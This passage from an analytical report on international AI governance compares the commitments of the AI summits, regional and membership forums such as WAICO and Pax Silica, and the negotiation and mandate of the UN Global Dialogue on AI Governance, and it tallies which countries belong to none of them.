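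The commitments also became softer. At Bletchley Park, governments "resolved" to act. In New Delhi, they "take note" of seven separate initiatives and guides, and the text uses the word "voluntary" ten times. It reads like a list of optional projects. For a government with few AI specialists, such a list could still be more useful than a paragraph about frontier models that nobody in the country is building.

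The choice of host, and a new American government that was hostile to regulation, seem to explain the summits' move away from safety at least as much as the longer guest lists do. The lists and the themes did change together, and a text that 90 governments can accept will tend to contain less than one written for ten. But India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all endorsed the Seoul ministerial statement's passages on weapons and loss of human control, so developing countries were evidently willing to sign strong language on safety when a host proposed it. The countries that refused the Paris text were two of the richest members of the inner circle. With only four summits to compare, one can't separate these causes with any confidence.

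### Who shaped the New Delhi text

The best available evidence is a revised draft of the declaration, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which EU officials sent to national delegations in Brussels on 10 February 2026, nine days before governments adopted the final text. The draft has the same sections, initiatives and commitments as the final text, which only corrects spelling and grammar, such as changing "complimentarily" to "complementarity", and fills in the signatories. The draft has the letters A, B and C in place of the signatories, and the word "number" in brackets in place of the number of countries.

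So nothing that delegates said in New Delhi changed the substance of the declaration, whether they represented rich countries, poor countries, companies or civil society. The same was true in Paris, where the text was also finished before the summit opened.

Governments could still have influenced the text earlier. The draft was marked "revised", which implies that somebody had commented on a previous version. EU governments had at least a working group to discuss it, and the document was marked for a limited set of recipients. The public record doesn't show whether Bhutan or Mozambique received the draft at the same stage, or whether India took up any of their suggestions. The EU files its papers and makes many of them available, while most foreign ministries don't, so the survival of this record in Brussels doesn't prove that the EU had more say.

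The content suggests that India, a developing country, shaped the text. Affordable access to AI, connectivity, locally relevant innovation and retraining all match or closely resemble priorities that the Advisory Body had found missing or neglected in earlier initiatives. But India was the host, with the power to write a first draft. Its success is evidence that hosting gives influence, and very little evidence about the influence of the other developing countries on the list.

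Civil society's formal position got worse between Paris and New Delhi. Ten organisations had sat in the Paris working group on governance, and several had signed the Paris statement. None signed the New Delhi declaration. The declaration praises "multistakeholder engagement", but there is no available evidence that such engagement changed any of its text. India could settle the question by publishing the successive drafts, with the proposed changes and the names of those who proposed them.

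### How many of the 118 have signed since

The Advisory Body did not name the 118 countries, but one can identify them fairly reliably by elimination. Membership lists show which eight Latin American and six African countries scored above zero. The ten that did so in the Asia and Pacific group were the nine Asian countries that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, plus Cyprus, a Council of Europe member that the UN places in this group. The one Eastern European country that scored zero must be Belarus, which is outside both the Council of Europe and the G20.

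Comparing the remaining countries with the first Paris list and the New Delhi list gives this result:

| UN regional group | Party to none in 2024 | Signed in Paris or New Delhi | Still party to none |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 48 | 9: Botswana, Djibouti, Ethiopia, Gambia, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Seychelles, Tanzania | 39 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 | 15: Bangladesh, Bhutan, Cambodia, Fiji, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Maldives, Myanmar, Nepal, Oman, Sri Lanka, Tajikistan, Thailand, Uzbekistan | 29 |
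| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 | 7: Bolivia, Cuba, Guatemala, Guyana, Paraguay, Suriname, Trinidad and Tobago | 18 |
| Eastern European | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 118 | 31 | 87 |

If the Advisory Body had added these two texts to its sample and kept its counting rule, its headline number would have fallen from 118 to about 87. That figure could be off by one or two if one of the African countries has been misidentified, and countries that joined the Paris statement late might lower it slightly. The estimate also excludes anything countries have joined outside the summits since 2024.

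Nearly all of the change comes from New Delhi. Only four of the 31 countries signed in Paris (Djibouti, Kazakhstan, Morocco and Thailand), and two of those signed again in New Delhi. The New Delhi summit did the most to shorten the list of absent countries, but its signatories agreed to less than those of any other text. The countries still absent are concentrated in the same regions as before. In Africa, 39 of 54 countries (72%) have signed none of the nine texts, and Fiji is the only Pacific island state among the 31.

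On a more generous reading of these numbers, a government that signs a weak declaration has at least had an official read it and a minister approve it, and may be easier to involve in something stronger later. Kenya signed the declaration at Bletchley Park and 15 months later was a founding member of an international platform. But Kenya was invited to the first summit, while most of the 31 arrived more than two years after the inner circle had started work.

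### What Switzerland has announced for June 2027

The fifth summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, an exhibition centre in Geneva. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The government has set two priorities, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026): AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The second priority returns safety to the official programme. The government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who led the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, to run the preparations.

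The aims are partly national, as they were for earlier hosts. In June 2025 the Swiss government wanted to highlight international law and fundamental rights, and to strengthen the country's position as a centre of research and innovation. By September 2026 Rösti was putting the second aim first. He told a Swiss industry forum that the main goal was to show that Switzerland offers the best basis for investing in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). He said businesses and researchers would supply most of the "innovation", while "trust" was mainly for governments. He may have chosen this emphasis for a business audience, but it fits Chesterman's observation about trade shows.

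The government currently estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs, which Netzwoche calls a rather small budget. Public money will cover part of it, and outside contributors will cover the rest. The government has promised that sponsors will have no influence over the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes. The promise is useful and more explicit than anything in the earlier hosts' documents cited here, but it doesn't prevent sponsors from attending and making their case like anyone else.

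Switzerland has not published a list of invited countries or a rule for choosing them. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, names only categories of participants: governments, international organisations, academia, the private sector and civil society. Swiss officials told ThePrint that they chose the name "Geneva AI Summit" to suggest inclusivity and neutrality (*Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights*, 2026). Rösti announced the summit's date at the Global Dialogue in July 2026. He also said there that developing countries' participation in AI will be one of the questions Switzerland wants to stress, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

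The preparations are more open than the guest list. A series of events called "Road to Geneva" includes consultations for governments, businesses, researchers and civil society, and anyone may announce an event on the summit's website. In the first round, ICT4Peace held a workshop in Zurich at the Swiss government's request, where 40 participants discussed the summit's aims and possible results, according to ICT4Peace (2026). The roundtable on 1 April was by invitation only, but the organisers also collected written submissions through an open call and sent the government a report on the roundtable and the submissions, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* (2026). If the summit's declaration includes proposals from those submissions, outsiders will be able to trace them, which they couldn't do for New Delhi.

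The UN's role is uncertain. *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026), a story by the Indian news agency ANI, reports that the ITU and other UN partners will co-host the summit. But Rösti was speaking at AI for Good, an annual event that the ITU organises in Geneva, and ANI may have confused the two events. The Swiss government's own announcements name no UN co-host. A timeline in ITU's *Side event AI4Good Global Summit* (2026) appears to place a "Swiss AI Action Summit" beside AI for Good at Palexpo in 2027, so the two may well share a venue. That would make attendance cheaper for small delegations, many of which already have diplomats in Geneva, though they would still need an invitation from Switzerland.

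## Regional meetings and membership groups: who may join and who is missing

A government that Switzerland does not invite to its 2027 AI summit can still discuss AI elsewhere. Neighbouring countries hold regional meetings, and older groups such as the G7 and the OECD have added AI to their work. The two newest groups are Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains, and the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), whose founding agreement China and 28 other countries signed in July 2026.

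After the New Delhi summit, about 87 countries were still party to none of the Advisory Body's seven texts or the two later summit declarations. Nineteen of them have since joined Pax Silica or WAICO. The remaining 68 include every Pacific island member of the UN except Fiji.

### Regional meetings

A Rwandan technology policy centre and the World Economic Forum hosted the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali, Rwanda, in April 2025. Over 2,000 delegates came from almost 100 countries. The summit produced a declaration for African governments, which 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed, according to Okolo and Raji. It also produced a proposal for a $60 billion Africa AI Fund to make early investments less risky and pay for infrastructure. The Advisory Body had estimated that building AI capacity in poorer countries worldwide would need at most $1 billion a year. Infrastructure costs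 more than training, but the $60 billion figure still looks more like a goal than a planned budget.

The African Union already had a continental AI strategy, which its Executive Council endorsed in July 2024. The strategy sorts risks into four groups: environmental, system-level (such as bias), structural (such as unemployment and unequal access) and risks to African values. The environmental risks include electronic waste and the water that data centres use. Little of this would have fitted the agenda Britain set for Bletchley Park. But the strategy is non-binding, and by July 2025 only about 13 African countries had a national AI strategy or draft policy.

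Latin American and Caribbean governments started earlier. Chile hosted their ministers and senior officials in October 2023, the month before the Bletchley summit. Brazil and Chile were the only countries in the region to endorse that summit's declaration. The ministers' Santiago Declaration adopts all ten principles of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and adds regional concerns such as preserving indigenous knowledge. Unlike the African strategy, it doesn't sort AI systems or risks into categories. A second meeting followed in Montevideo, Uruguay, in October 2024. A working group led by Chile is responsible for setting up a permanent Intergovernmental Council on AI for Latin America. Without a permanent council, the meetings depend on a government offering to host, as the AI summits do.

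The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had ten members when it published its *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in February 2024, and because it decides by consensus, all ten had to accept the guide. Later that year, the Advisory Body counted seven of them (Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Thailand and Vietnam) among the 118 countries that were party to none of the initiatives in its sample. The guide contains seven principles similar to the OECD's and three levels of risk, with closer human control at higher levels. It includes case studies and templates that a company can use to assess its own systems, which makes it more practical than the African strategy. Unlike the EU's AI Act, it has no category of unacceptable uses.

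Members of a regional group can have an equal formal say but contribute very different amounts. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) led development of the ASEAN guide and chairs the working group that now leads ASEAN's work on AI, according to IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance*. The group's tasks include shaping regional frameworks on policy, safety and standards. At a meeting with Japan in Hanoi, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, described plans for an ASEAN AI Safety Network. Laos has the same formal say in this work as Singapore, but it probably has far fewer officials available for drafting.

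### Older groups with restricted membership

A country can't apply to join the G7. Its seven members agree texts among themselves, with the EU taking part. In 2023, under Japan's chairmanship, they began the Hiroshima AI Process. The process produced a code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI, and later a framework for companies to report on their practices. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that the G7 updated the reporting framework in May 2026, but that the leaders' texts from their summit in Évian, France, the following month did not mention the Hiroshima process.

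The host of a G7 summit can invite guests, and France invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea to join the discussions at Évian. It also invited executives from AI companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral AI, and the leaders discussed regulation with technology executives over lunch. The head of a large AI company therefore had a better chance of discussing AI rules with the G7 than most national leaders did.

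The OECD has 38 members and admits new ones only when all of them agree. Adhering to its AI principles is easier, and Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay have done so without joining the organisation. When the Global Partnership on AI began working jointly with the OECD in 2024, its members from outside the OECD were Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Senegal was the partnership's only African member, and China did not belong to it.

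The G20 is unusual in including both the United States and China. It has 19 member countries, the EU and, since 2023, the African Union. Members decide by consensus and take turns in the chair. The group's main product on AI is still the set of principles it took from the OECD in 2019, although Okolo and Raji note that Brazil and South Africa also formed AI initiatives while leading the group. South Africa is the only African country with its own seat. The others share the African Union's seat, which would not have counted under the Advisory Body's counting rule.

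BRICS began as a group of large emerging economies (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) and has since admitted others, including Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Iran. Existing members choose new ones by consensus. In July 2025 the group's leaders issued a statement on AI governance that gave the UN the central role. The more practical work seems to be commercial. China Daily's *Key alliances launched to boost China-BRICS AI cooperation* (2025) reports that a China-BRICS centre for AI cooperation launched a committee of companies later that month. It says the committee's first product was guidance for AI firms expanding abroad.

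The Council of Europe's AI convention is intended to be worldwide, but it restricts who may join. Under the text in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), Council of Europe members, the EU and the non-members that helped draft the convention may sign it. Any other country must wait until the convention enters into force, which had not happened by the end of June 2026, and then needs an invitation that all existing parties support. No African state or Pacific island state helped draft the convention, so none can join yet.

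The convention had 16 signatories in July 2025 and 21 in mid-June 2026. None of the first 16 came from the Global South, although Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay had taken part in the drafting and could have signed.

### The World AI Cooperation Organisation

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025. No country formally announced that it would join until the signing ceremony in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). At a cabinet meeting three days before the ceremony, Indonesia's president ordered his government to sign, according to the Indonesian news agency ANTARA.

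Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members, and China's legislature had become the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The organisation was still preparing to become fully operational.

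Any state may join WAICO. A Council makes its decisions, a Secretariat carries them out, and the Council may admit non-member states as observers, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a report from SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China. In August WAICO had not settled its leadership and governance. These matter more than open membership because they will determine whether Lesotho and Togo can ever outvote China, which proposed the organisation and hosts its headquarters.

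WAICO's priorities are to build AI capacity in developing countries, to match countries that need AI technology with suppliers, and to support the UN's work on AI. It has no results of its own yet, but China has made offers, including 5,000 training places over five years, centres for applying AI in Southeast Asia, Africa and other regions, and wider access to a Chinese weather-warning system, according to Starr (2026), in *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group*. Some members also have commercial aims. Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, hopes to use the organisation to promote Russian AI abroad.

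The United States, Japan, India and every EU country are absent. Only four of the 29 original signatories are in the top 30 of the Global AI Index, which Tortoise Media, a British publisher, compiles from measures of innovation, implementation and investment. China ranks second, Malaysia 24th, Brazil 25th and Russia 29th. China would therefore have to provide most of the technical expertise that the other members hope to gain.

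Tanner and colleagues also summarise a private discussion among AI governance specialists a week after the signing. Speakers said WAICO was more about optics than clear commitments, and that it had few high-level signatories and few African participants. The criticism about commitments is fair so far, but the one about Africa is wrong, since ten of the 29 signatories were African. The signatories' rank wasn't especially low either. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan each sent a deputy prime minister, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

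### Pax Silica

Pax Silica has a narrower subject, the supply chains for semiconductors, rare earths and AI, and the US State Department coordinates it. Governments join by signing a non-binding declaration. Ten partners joined around the group's second summit, in Washington in June 2026. Five were Latin American (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama), and the others were Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU. This brought the total to 24, which matches Starr's list of 20 July. Kazakhstan is the only country in both Pax Silica and WAICO.

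Some governments take part more loosely. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement, and more than 12 affiliated countries attended the June summit. Canada, France and Italy belong to the G7 but are not on the list of members, although the EU's signature gives France and Italy an indirect connection.

The June summit produced a statement on AI and economic growth that the United States and 34 other countries signed. A few days later the State Department invited applications for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The first would test a system for moving chips, AI equipment and critical minerals through customs faster, starting with Panama's ports. It is hard to tell what else membership involves. In a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, several specialists questioned what Pax Silica offers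 without a public framework or roadmap. They also thought many members wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models, after the US government had held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. If so, some governments joined mainly to avoid being cut off and had little interest in shaping the declaration.

No African or Pacific island country is a member. Several African countries mine minerals that the chip and battery industries need, so they have a stake in these supply chains.

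### What each kind of forum lacks

The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to UN Scientific Panel figures reported by Tanner and colleagues. A forum that includes neither country therefore leaves out roughly nine-tenths of this computing power. The African and Southeast Asian forums include nearly all the countries in their regions, but by this measure their members have almost none of the capacity to build frontier AI.

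| Forum | Countries | African countries | United States or China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kigali declaration | 49 | 49 | Neither |
| ASEAN guide | 10 | 0 | Neither |
| G7 | 7 | 0 | United States |
| Global Partnership on AI with the OECD, 2024 | 44 | 1 | United States |
| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories | 0 | United States (signed, not ratified) |
| Pax Silica | 23 and the EU | 0 | United States |
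| BRICS | 10, or 11 with Saudi Arabia | 3 | China |
| WAICO, August 2026 | 37 | 13 | China |
| G20 | 19, the EU and the African Union | 1 | Both |

Ethiopia's government can work with its neighbours on a continental strategy that covers water use and unemployment, but the African Union can't require an American or Chinese company to test a model before releasing it. African governments can still set conditions for selling AI in their own markets, and would have more bargaining power if they did so together, but none of the African texts described above obliges them to.

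The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, so it can contribute something to Pax Silica that no African country can. Pax Silica members' decisions about who gets chips could affect whether a data centre in Addis Ababa opens, but Ethiopia would have no part in those decisions. Adding African governments to the group would be fairer, though it would not by itself give them any control over the machines.

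WAICO doesn't fit neatly on either side of this divide. It gives its 13 African members a formal place beside China, one of the two leading AI powers, which the Kigali declaration does not. South Africa also has such a place through the G20 and BRICS, and Ethiopia through BRICS. What the African members can do with their place in WAICO depends on the Council's voting rules and on whether China lets the organisation discuss Chinese companies. WAICO's stated priorities are about spreading AI, and Chinese frontier models probably won't become a regular agenda item.

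### The countries that belong to almost none

Some countries that were party to no AI governance initiative have since joined Pax Silica or WAICO. The table starts with the 87 such countries that remained after the Paris and New Delhi summits and removes any that belong to either group.

| UN regional group | Party to none after New Delhi | Joined WAICO or Pax Silica | Still party to none |
|---|---|---|---|
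| African | 39 | 7: Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Lesotho, Sudan, Togo, Zambia | 32 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 29 | 6: Brunei, Laos, Malaysia, Pakistan, Qatar, Vietnam | 23 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 18 | 5: Dominica, El Salvador, Nicaragua, Panama, Venezuela | 13 |
| Eastern European | 1 | 1: Belarus | 0 |
| Total | 87 | 19 | 68 |

WAICO accounts for 16 of the 19, and Pax Silica for El Salvador, Panama and Qatar. The total of 68 may be slightly too high, because WAICO's 38th founding member and some of the 34 countries that signed the American statement in June could also be on the list. The total also mixes different kinds of commitment, since WAICO's members signed a treaty and Pax Silica's members signed a declaration.

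The African figure is much smaller if regional texts are counted. Only six African Union members did not endorse the Kigali declaration, so at least 26 of the 32 African countries did. Some of the 13 Latin American and Caribbean countries may have taken part in the Santiago or Montevideo meetings. Asia has no continent-wide equivalent. The 23 countries left in the Asia and Pacific group include Iraq, Jordan, Mongolia, Yemen and 11 Pacific island states: Kiribati, the Marshall Islands, Micronesia, Nauru, Palau, Papua New Guinea, Samoa, Solomon Islands, Tonga, Tuvalu and Vanuatu.

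In 2023, Pacific ministers agreed the Lagatoi Declaration on digital transformation, which has an action plan running to 2030. But it covers information technology in general, and Okolo and Raji found no separate AI governance framework in the region's developing countries as of mid-2025. They attribute this partly to isolation and poor infrastructure, which make basic digital services more urgent. Two governments had started on national plans, with Papua New Guinea finalising a framework for adopting AI and Fiji intending to have one by 2027.

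The Commonwealth, an association of 56 countries, most of them former British territories, offers another way to take part in AI governance. Its AI consortium began in April 2023, before the first AI summit. Rwanda leads it, and the 11 other countries promoting it include Fiji, Antigua and Barbuda, the Bahamas and Seychelles. Those four were not party to any of the initiatives in the Advisory Body's sample. The consortium runs training courses, a start-up incubator and working groups, including one on policy. It has not produced an agreement on how to govern AI, but small island states may benefit more from the training than from signing such an agreement.

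WAICO is also open to the remaining Pacific states. Joining would be diplomatically awkward for the Marshall Islands, Palau and Tuvalu, because they recognise Taiwan instead of the government in Beijing. The other eight do not have that problem, but they would need to find officials to send to Shanghai.

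## How the UN dialogue got its mandate, and what the mandate allows

Resolution 79/325 opened the Global Dialogue to every UN member, so Kiribati, Saint Kitts and Nevis and the 66 other countries left at the end of that count need no invitation. During the negotiations, states considered and dropped a standing UN body on AI, a further Assembly resolution on AI governance and a negotiated declaration. They settled on a yearly meeting of at most two days, with no budget of its own and only two sessions scheduled.

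### What the UN had before August 2025

The UN already had texts and events on AI. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation applies to nearly every country, but it sets out ethical principles and policy goals for governments to carry out at home.

In July 2025, less than seven weeks before the Assembly created the Global Dialogue, the ITU held a similarly named "AI Governance Dialogue" at its annual AI for Good summit. A telecoms regulator from the United Arab Emirates and France's AI envoy chaired the ITU's event. Ministers and more than ten thousand other participants from around 170 countries took part, according to the *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025). The statement covers capacity-building, compatible rules and technical standards, and also the governance of computing power, which the Assembly's later list of topics doesn't mention. But it presents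 these points as the two chairs' vision. No Assembly decision fixed the event's subjects, chose its chairs or required the ITU to hold it again.

The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian AI in 2024. The United States led the first, 78/265, which promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and passed without a vote (Mishra, 2024, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*). China led the second, 78/311, on capacity-building. Neither set up a regular meeting. Any state could raise AI in the Assembly, at UNESCO or at the ITU, but until 2025 there was no meeting dedicated to comparing all governments' AI rules.

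### From a proposal to the first drafts

The Advisory Body proposed a twice-yearly policy dialogue that would draw on a scientific panel's expertise and work towards a multilateral framework for governing AI, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The Global Digital Compact left the Dialogue's terms to later talks. The President of the General Assembly, whom the members elect each year to chair it, then appointed the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain to run those talks, according to Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel*.

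The talks opened on 17 January 2025. Six weeks later the two ambassadors summarised what they had heard in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities for the establishment* (2025). The Dialogue would meet "at least once annually" alongside existing UN conferences. Its outputs would be non-binding, so even at this early stage the Dialogue was not going to have the power to make rules. The paper also called for "active measures" to help developing countries take part.

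The first full draft, on 19 March, proposed a segment for heads of state and government and a first session in New York that September. It also named the UN bodies that would run the Dialogue: the ITU, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025).

Revision 1, on 15 May, would have created a "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary body of the General Assembly that met twice a year. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), the Plenary would have discussed the Scientific Panel's work, elected half of the committee that chose the Panel's members, and set the date and place of each Dialogue. The Dialogue's chairs, in years when it met in New York, would have consulted governments on a declaration for the Assembly to adopt. Of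 all the drafts, this one came closest to the Advisory Body's proposal, because governments would have had somewhere to continue the discussion between the annual meetings.

The Plenary stayed in the draft for 20 days. Revision 2, on 4 June, removed it and the names of the three UN bodies, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). In their covering letter, published by the United Nations (2025), the ambassadors said they had worked from member states' edits and added their own compromises where states disagreed. They didn't name the states that had objected to the Plenary.

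### From revision 2 to the final text

The rest of the negotiation was largely about what the Dialogue should lead to. The table compares the UN General Assembly draft of 4 June with the two later drafts and the text that states adopted.

| | Revision 2, 4 June | Revision 3, 24 June | Revision 4, 17 July | Final text, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result beyond the chairs' summaries | A chapter on AI governance in the Compact's review | An Assembly resolution on AI governance before the review | A negotiated declaration, as an input to the review | Consultations to agree "common understandings", as an input to the review |
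| Who leads that work | Not stated | Two new co-facilitators | The co-facilitators of the Compact's review | The chairs of the second Dialogue |
| Topics | Six | Seven, with open-source AI added | Seven | Seven |
| Text on capacity | "Capacity gaps" and nothing more | Access to applications, computing and skills | Same | Same |
| Military AI | Excluded only indirectly | Outside the resolution | Outside the resolution and the Dialogue's activities | Same as revision 4 |
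| Places | Geneva in 2026, New York in 2027 | The same, then alternating | Same as revision 3 | Same as revision 3 |
| The future | The Dialogue "shall be reviewed" | Its continuation "may be considered and decided" | Same as revision 3 | Same as revision 3 |
| Donations | Voluntary | Voluntary and made public | Same as revision 3 | Same as revision 3 |

The dialogue's planned outcome got weaker at each step after revision 3. The UN General Assembly draft of 24 June provided for a full resolution on AI governance, which CADE describes as contentious in the talks. In the draft of 17 July, this had become a declaration that governments would negotiate and that companies and civil society groups could also endorse.

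Costa Rica's ambassador, Chan Valverde (2025), and her Spanish colleague evidently hoped this would be the last draft. They put it under a "silence procedure", in which a text counts as agreed unless a state objects before a deadline, in this case 1 p.m. the next day. A fifth revision followed on 1 August, so at least one government presumably objected. In the text the Assembly adopted, "consultations" had replaced "negotiations", and the word "declaration" was gone.

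The drafts became more detailed, by contrast, on capacity and military AI. Revision 2 had only two words on capacity, the main concern of most developing countries. Revision 3 listed access to AI applications, high-performance computing and related skills, and added a separate paragraph on how UN agencies should help. It also explicitly excluded military AI from the resolution, and revision 4 extended that exclusion to everything the Dialogue does.

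### Who pressed for the changes

The clearest evidence concerns the Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries that negotiated together with China. In mid-June the coalition announced that it could not support revision 2, according to *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), an account by Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation that followed the talks. The coalition wanted arrangements that put support for developing countries first and confirmed the leading role of governments. The longer passages on capacity appeared in the next draft, a week later. The timing doesn't prove that the coalition got them inserted, but that is the most likely explanation.

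Kenya negotiated for the Group of 77. Iraq, speaking for the coalition on the day of adoption, named four priorities: capacity-building, a meaningful part in nominating experts, "a clear outcome for the dialogue" and continuity (Group of 77, 2025). The coalition did well on the first two. The final text includes a clause, missing from revision 4, under which the Secretary-General is to consider member states' nominations for the Scientific Panel. The coalition joined the consensus even though it did poorly on the other two priorities, since the declaration had been dropped and the Dialogue's future was left open.

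It is harder to say who defeated the resolution and the declaration, because the drafts don't record who asked for which change. The United States is an obvious suspect, given what its officials said the following month. But some opposition to a negotiated outcome came from people who wanted the Dialogue to succeed. Global Partners Digital urged states to keep the forum away from "purely state negotiated outcomes", because companies, researchers and civil society groups would be excluded while governments negotiated the text.

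That worry had some basis in how states wrote the resolution. The timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025) lists twelve consultations and readings with member states between January and June, and two sessions with everyone else. Organisations could also send written comments for three weeks in February. Rahimi-Midani complained in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger Over Inclusion* (2025) that the two sessions lasted only a couple of hours each. This fits Natorski's argument that states keep the final say in AI diplomacy even where they describe a process as multistakeholder.

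The President of the General Assembly submitted the draft resolution on 18 August, according to the UN General Assembly record, as is common for a text that all members have negotiated. The United States did not sponsor it, and people who credit it to the United States are probably thinking of resolution 78/265, the American-led text of the year before.

### What the Dialogue may discuss

The operative paragraphs, meaning the numbered ones that decide or request something, take up about three pages and also cover the Scientific Panel. Paragraph 4 makes the Dialogue a platform for discussing international cooperation and sharing lessons. It has two stated aims: to help AI contribute to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and to close digital divides. The UN General Assembly text then lists seven topics:

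- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in countries' capacity to use and build AI
- social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects
- whether different countries' approaches to governance are compatible
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open AI models

The list is broad enough to cover almost any civilian subject. A government could raise the release of a dangerous frontier model under the first topic, or a chip shortage under the second. The word "including" before the list may also allow other subjects that serve the two aims. According to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, the organisers grouped the seven topics into four clusters for the first session, with safety and the compatibility of national rules in the same cluster.

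The mandate's one firm limit is that it excludes military AI. States put this limit in the resolution's preamble, but its wording covers the activities of both the Dialogue and the Panel. Global Partners Digital objected during the talks that the limit could exclude "dual-use" systems, which have both civilian and military uses. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help a hospital or an army. The Dialogue can presumably discuss the model's use in hospitals, but a government that wants to avoid the subject could argue that the model should be discussed elsewhere. CSIS reads the exclusion as a sign that states prefer to keep military AI in separate security forums. Despite the limit, Guterres called for controls on autonomous weapons when he opened the first session, as Tanner and colleagues report.

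### Two days, two chairs and a summary

Under paragraph 5, the Dialogue meets every year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. It is held alongside an existing UN conference, which saves travel for delegates already attending. The meeting includes a plenary session for all participants with a segment for senior government figures, a presentation of the Scientific Panel's report, and discussions by theme. If each of the 193 member states spoke for five minutes, the speeches would take about 16 hours, or both days. The time limit alone makes it unlikely that the Dialogue could negotiate anything detailed.

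Under paragraph 7, the President of the General Assembly appoints two chairs for each session, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The chairs choose the main topics and write the summary. This rule guarantees developing countries a share of the chair at every meeting, which no AI summit or membership group described so far does. Estonia and El Salvador held the posts in 2026. For 2027 the President chose Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, according to the United Nations. Saint Kitts and Nevis is one of the 68 countries that are party to none of the texts or groups counted above, and El Salvador had been among the 118 in the Advisory Body's count.

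Because states don't negotiate the summary, the chairs can record a disagreement, or a proposal that one large country dislikes, without a long dispute over wording. However, Global Partners Digital points out that such a text carries less political weight.

Only paragraph 8 of the mandate allows for an agreed result. It says the chairs of the second Dialogue "will hold intergovernmental consultations" to agree on priority areas for international AI governance. The ambassador of a Caribbean state with about 50,000 people will help to lead these talks. The consultations are among governments, but the chairs must take account of the earlier summaries and of contributions from other participants. The result then goes to the review of the Global Digital Compact. The paragraph doesn't specify the result's form or length, or what happens if the governments can't agree.

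The Dialogue cannot inspect a company, demand information from a government or issue a rule. The resolution allows the Scientific Panel to form working groups but makes no similar provision for the Dialogue. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, praised the resolution for its detail, contrasting it with the vague commitments common in multilateral agreements. They are right about dates, chairs and outputs, but the resolution is not precise about what the meeting should change in the world.

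### Who pays

Under paragraph 10, the Secretary-General is asked to support the Dialogue "within existing resources and mandates", so the staff and money must come from the UN's existing work. According to Global Partners Digital, the ITU, UNESCO, the digital office and the Secretary-General's office share the job in practice. They include the three bodies that revision 2 had removed from the text.

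The arrangement came at a bad time for the UN, which, according to Mishra and Manger, was cutting its workforce and planning to move posts from New York and Geneva to cheaper places. The digital office, which has a central role in both the Dialogue and the Panel, had secured only a handful of posts and relied heavily on voluntary funding. In December 2024, a UN budget committee had recommended phasing in the Compact's funding and asked for some of the office's functions to be clarified.

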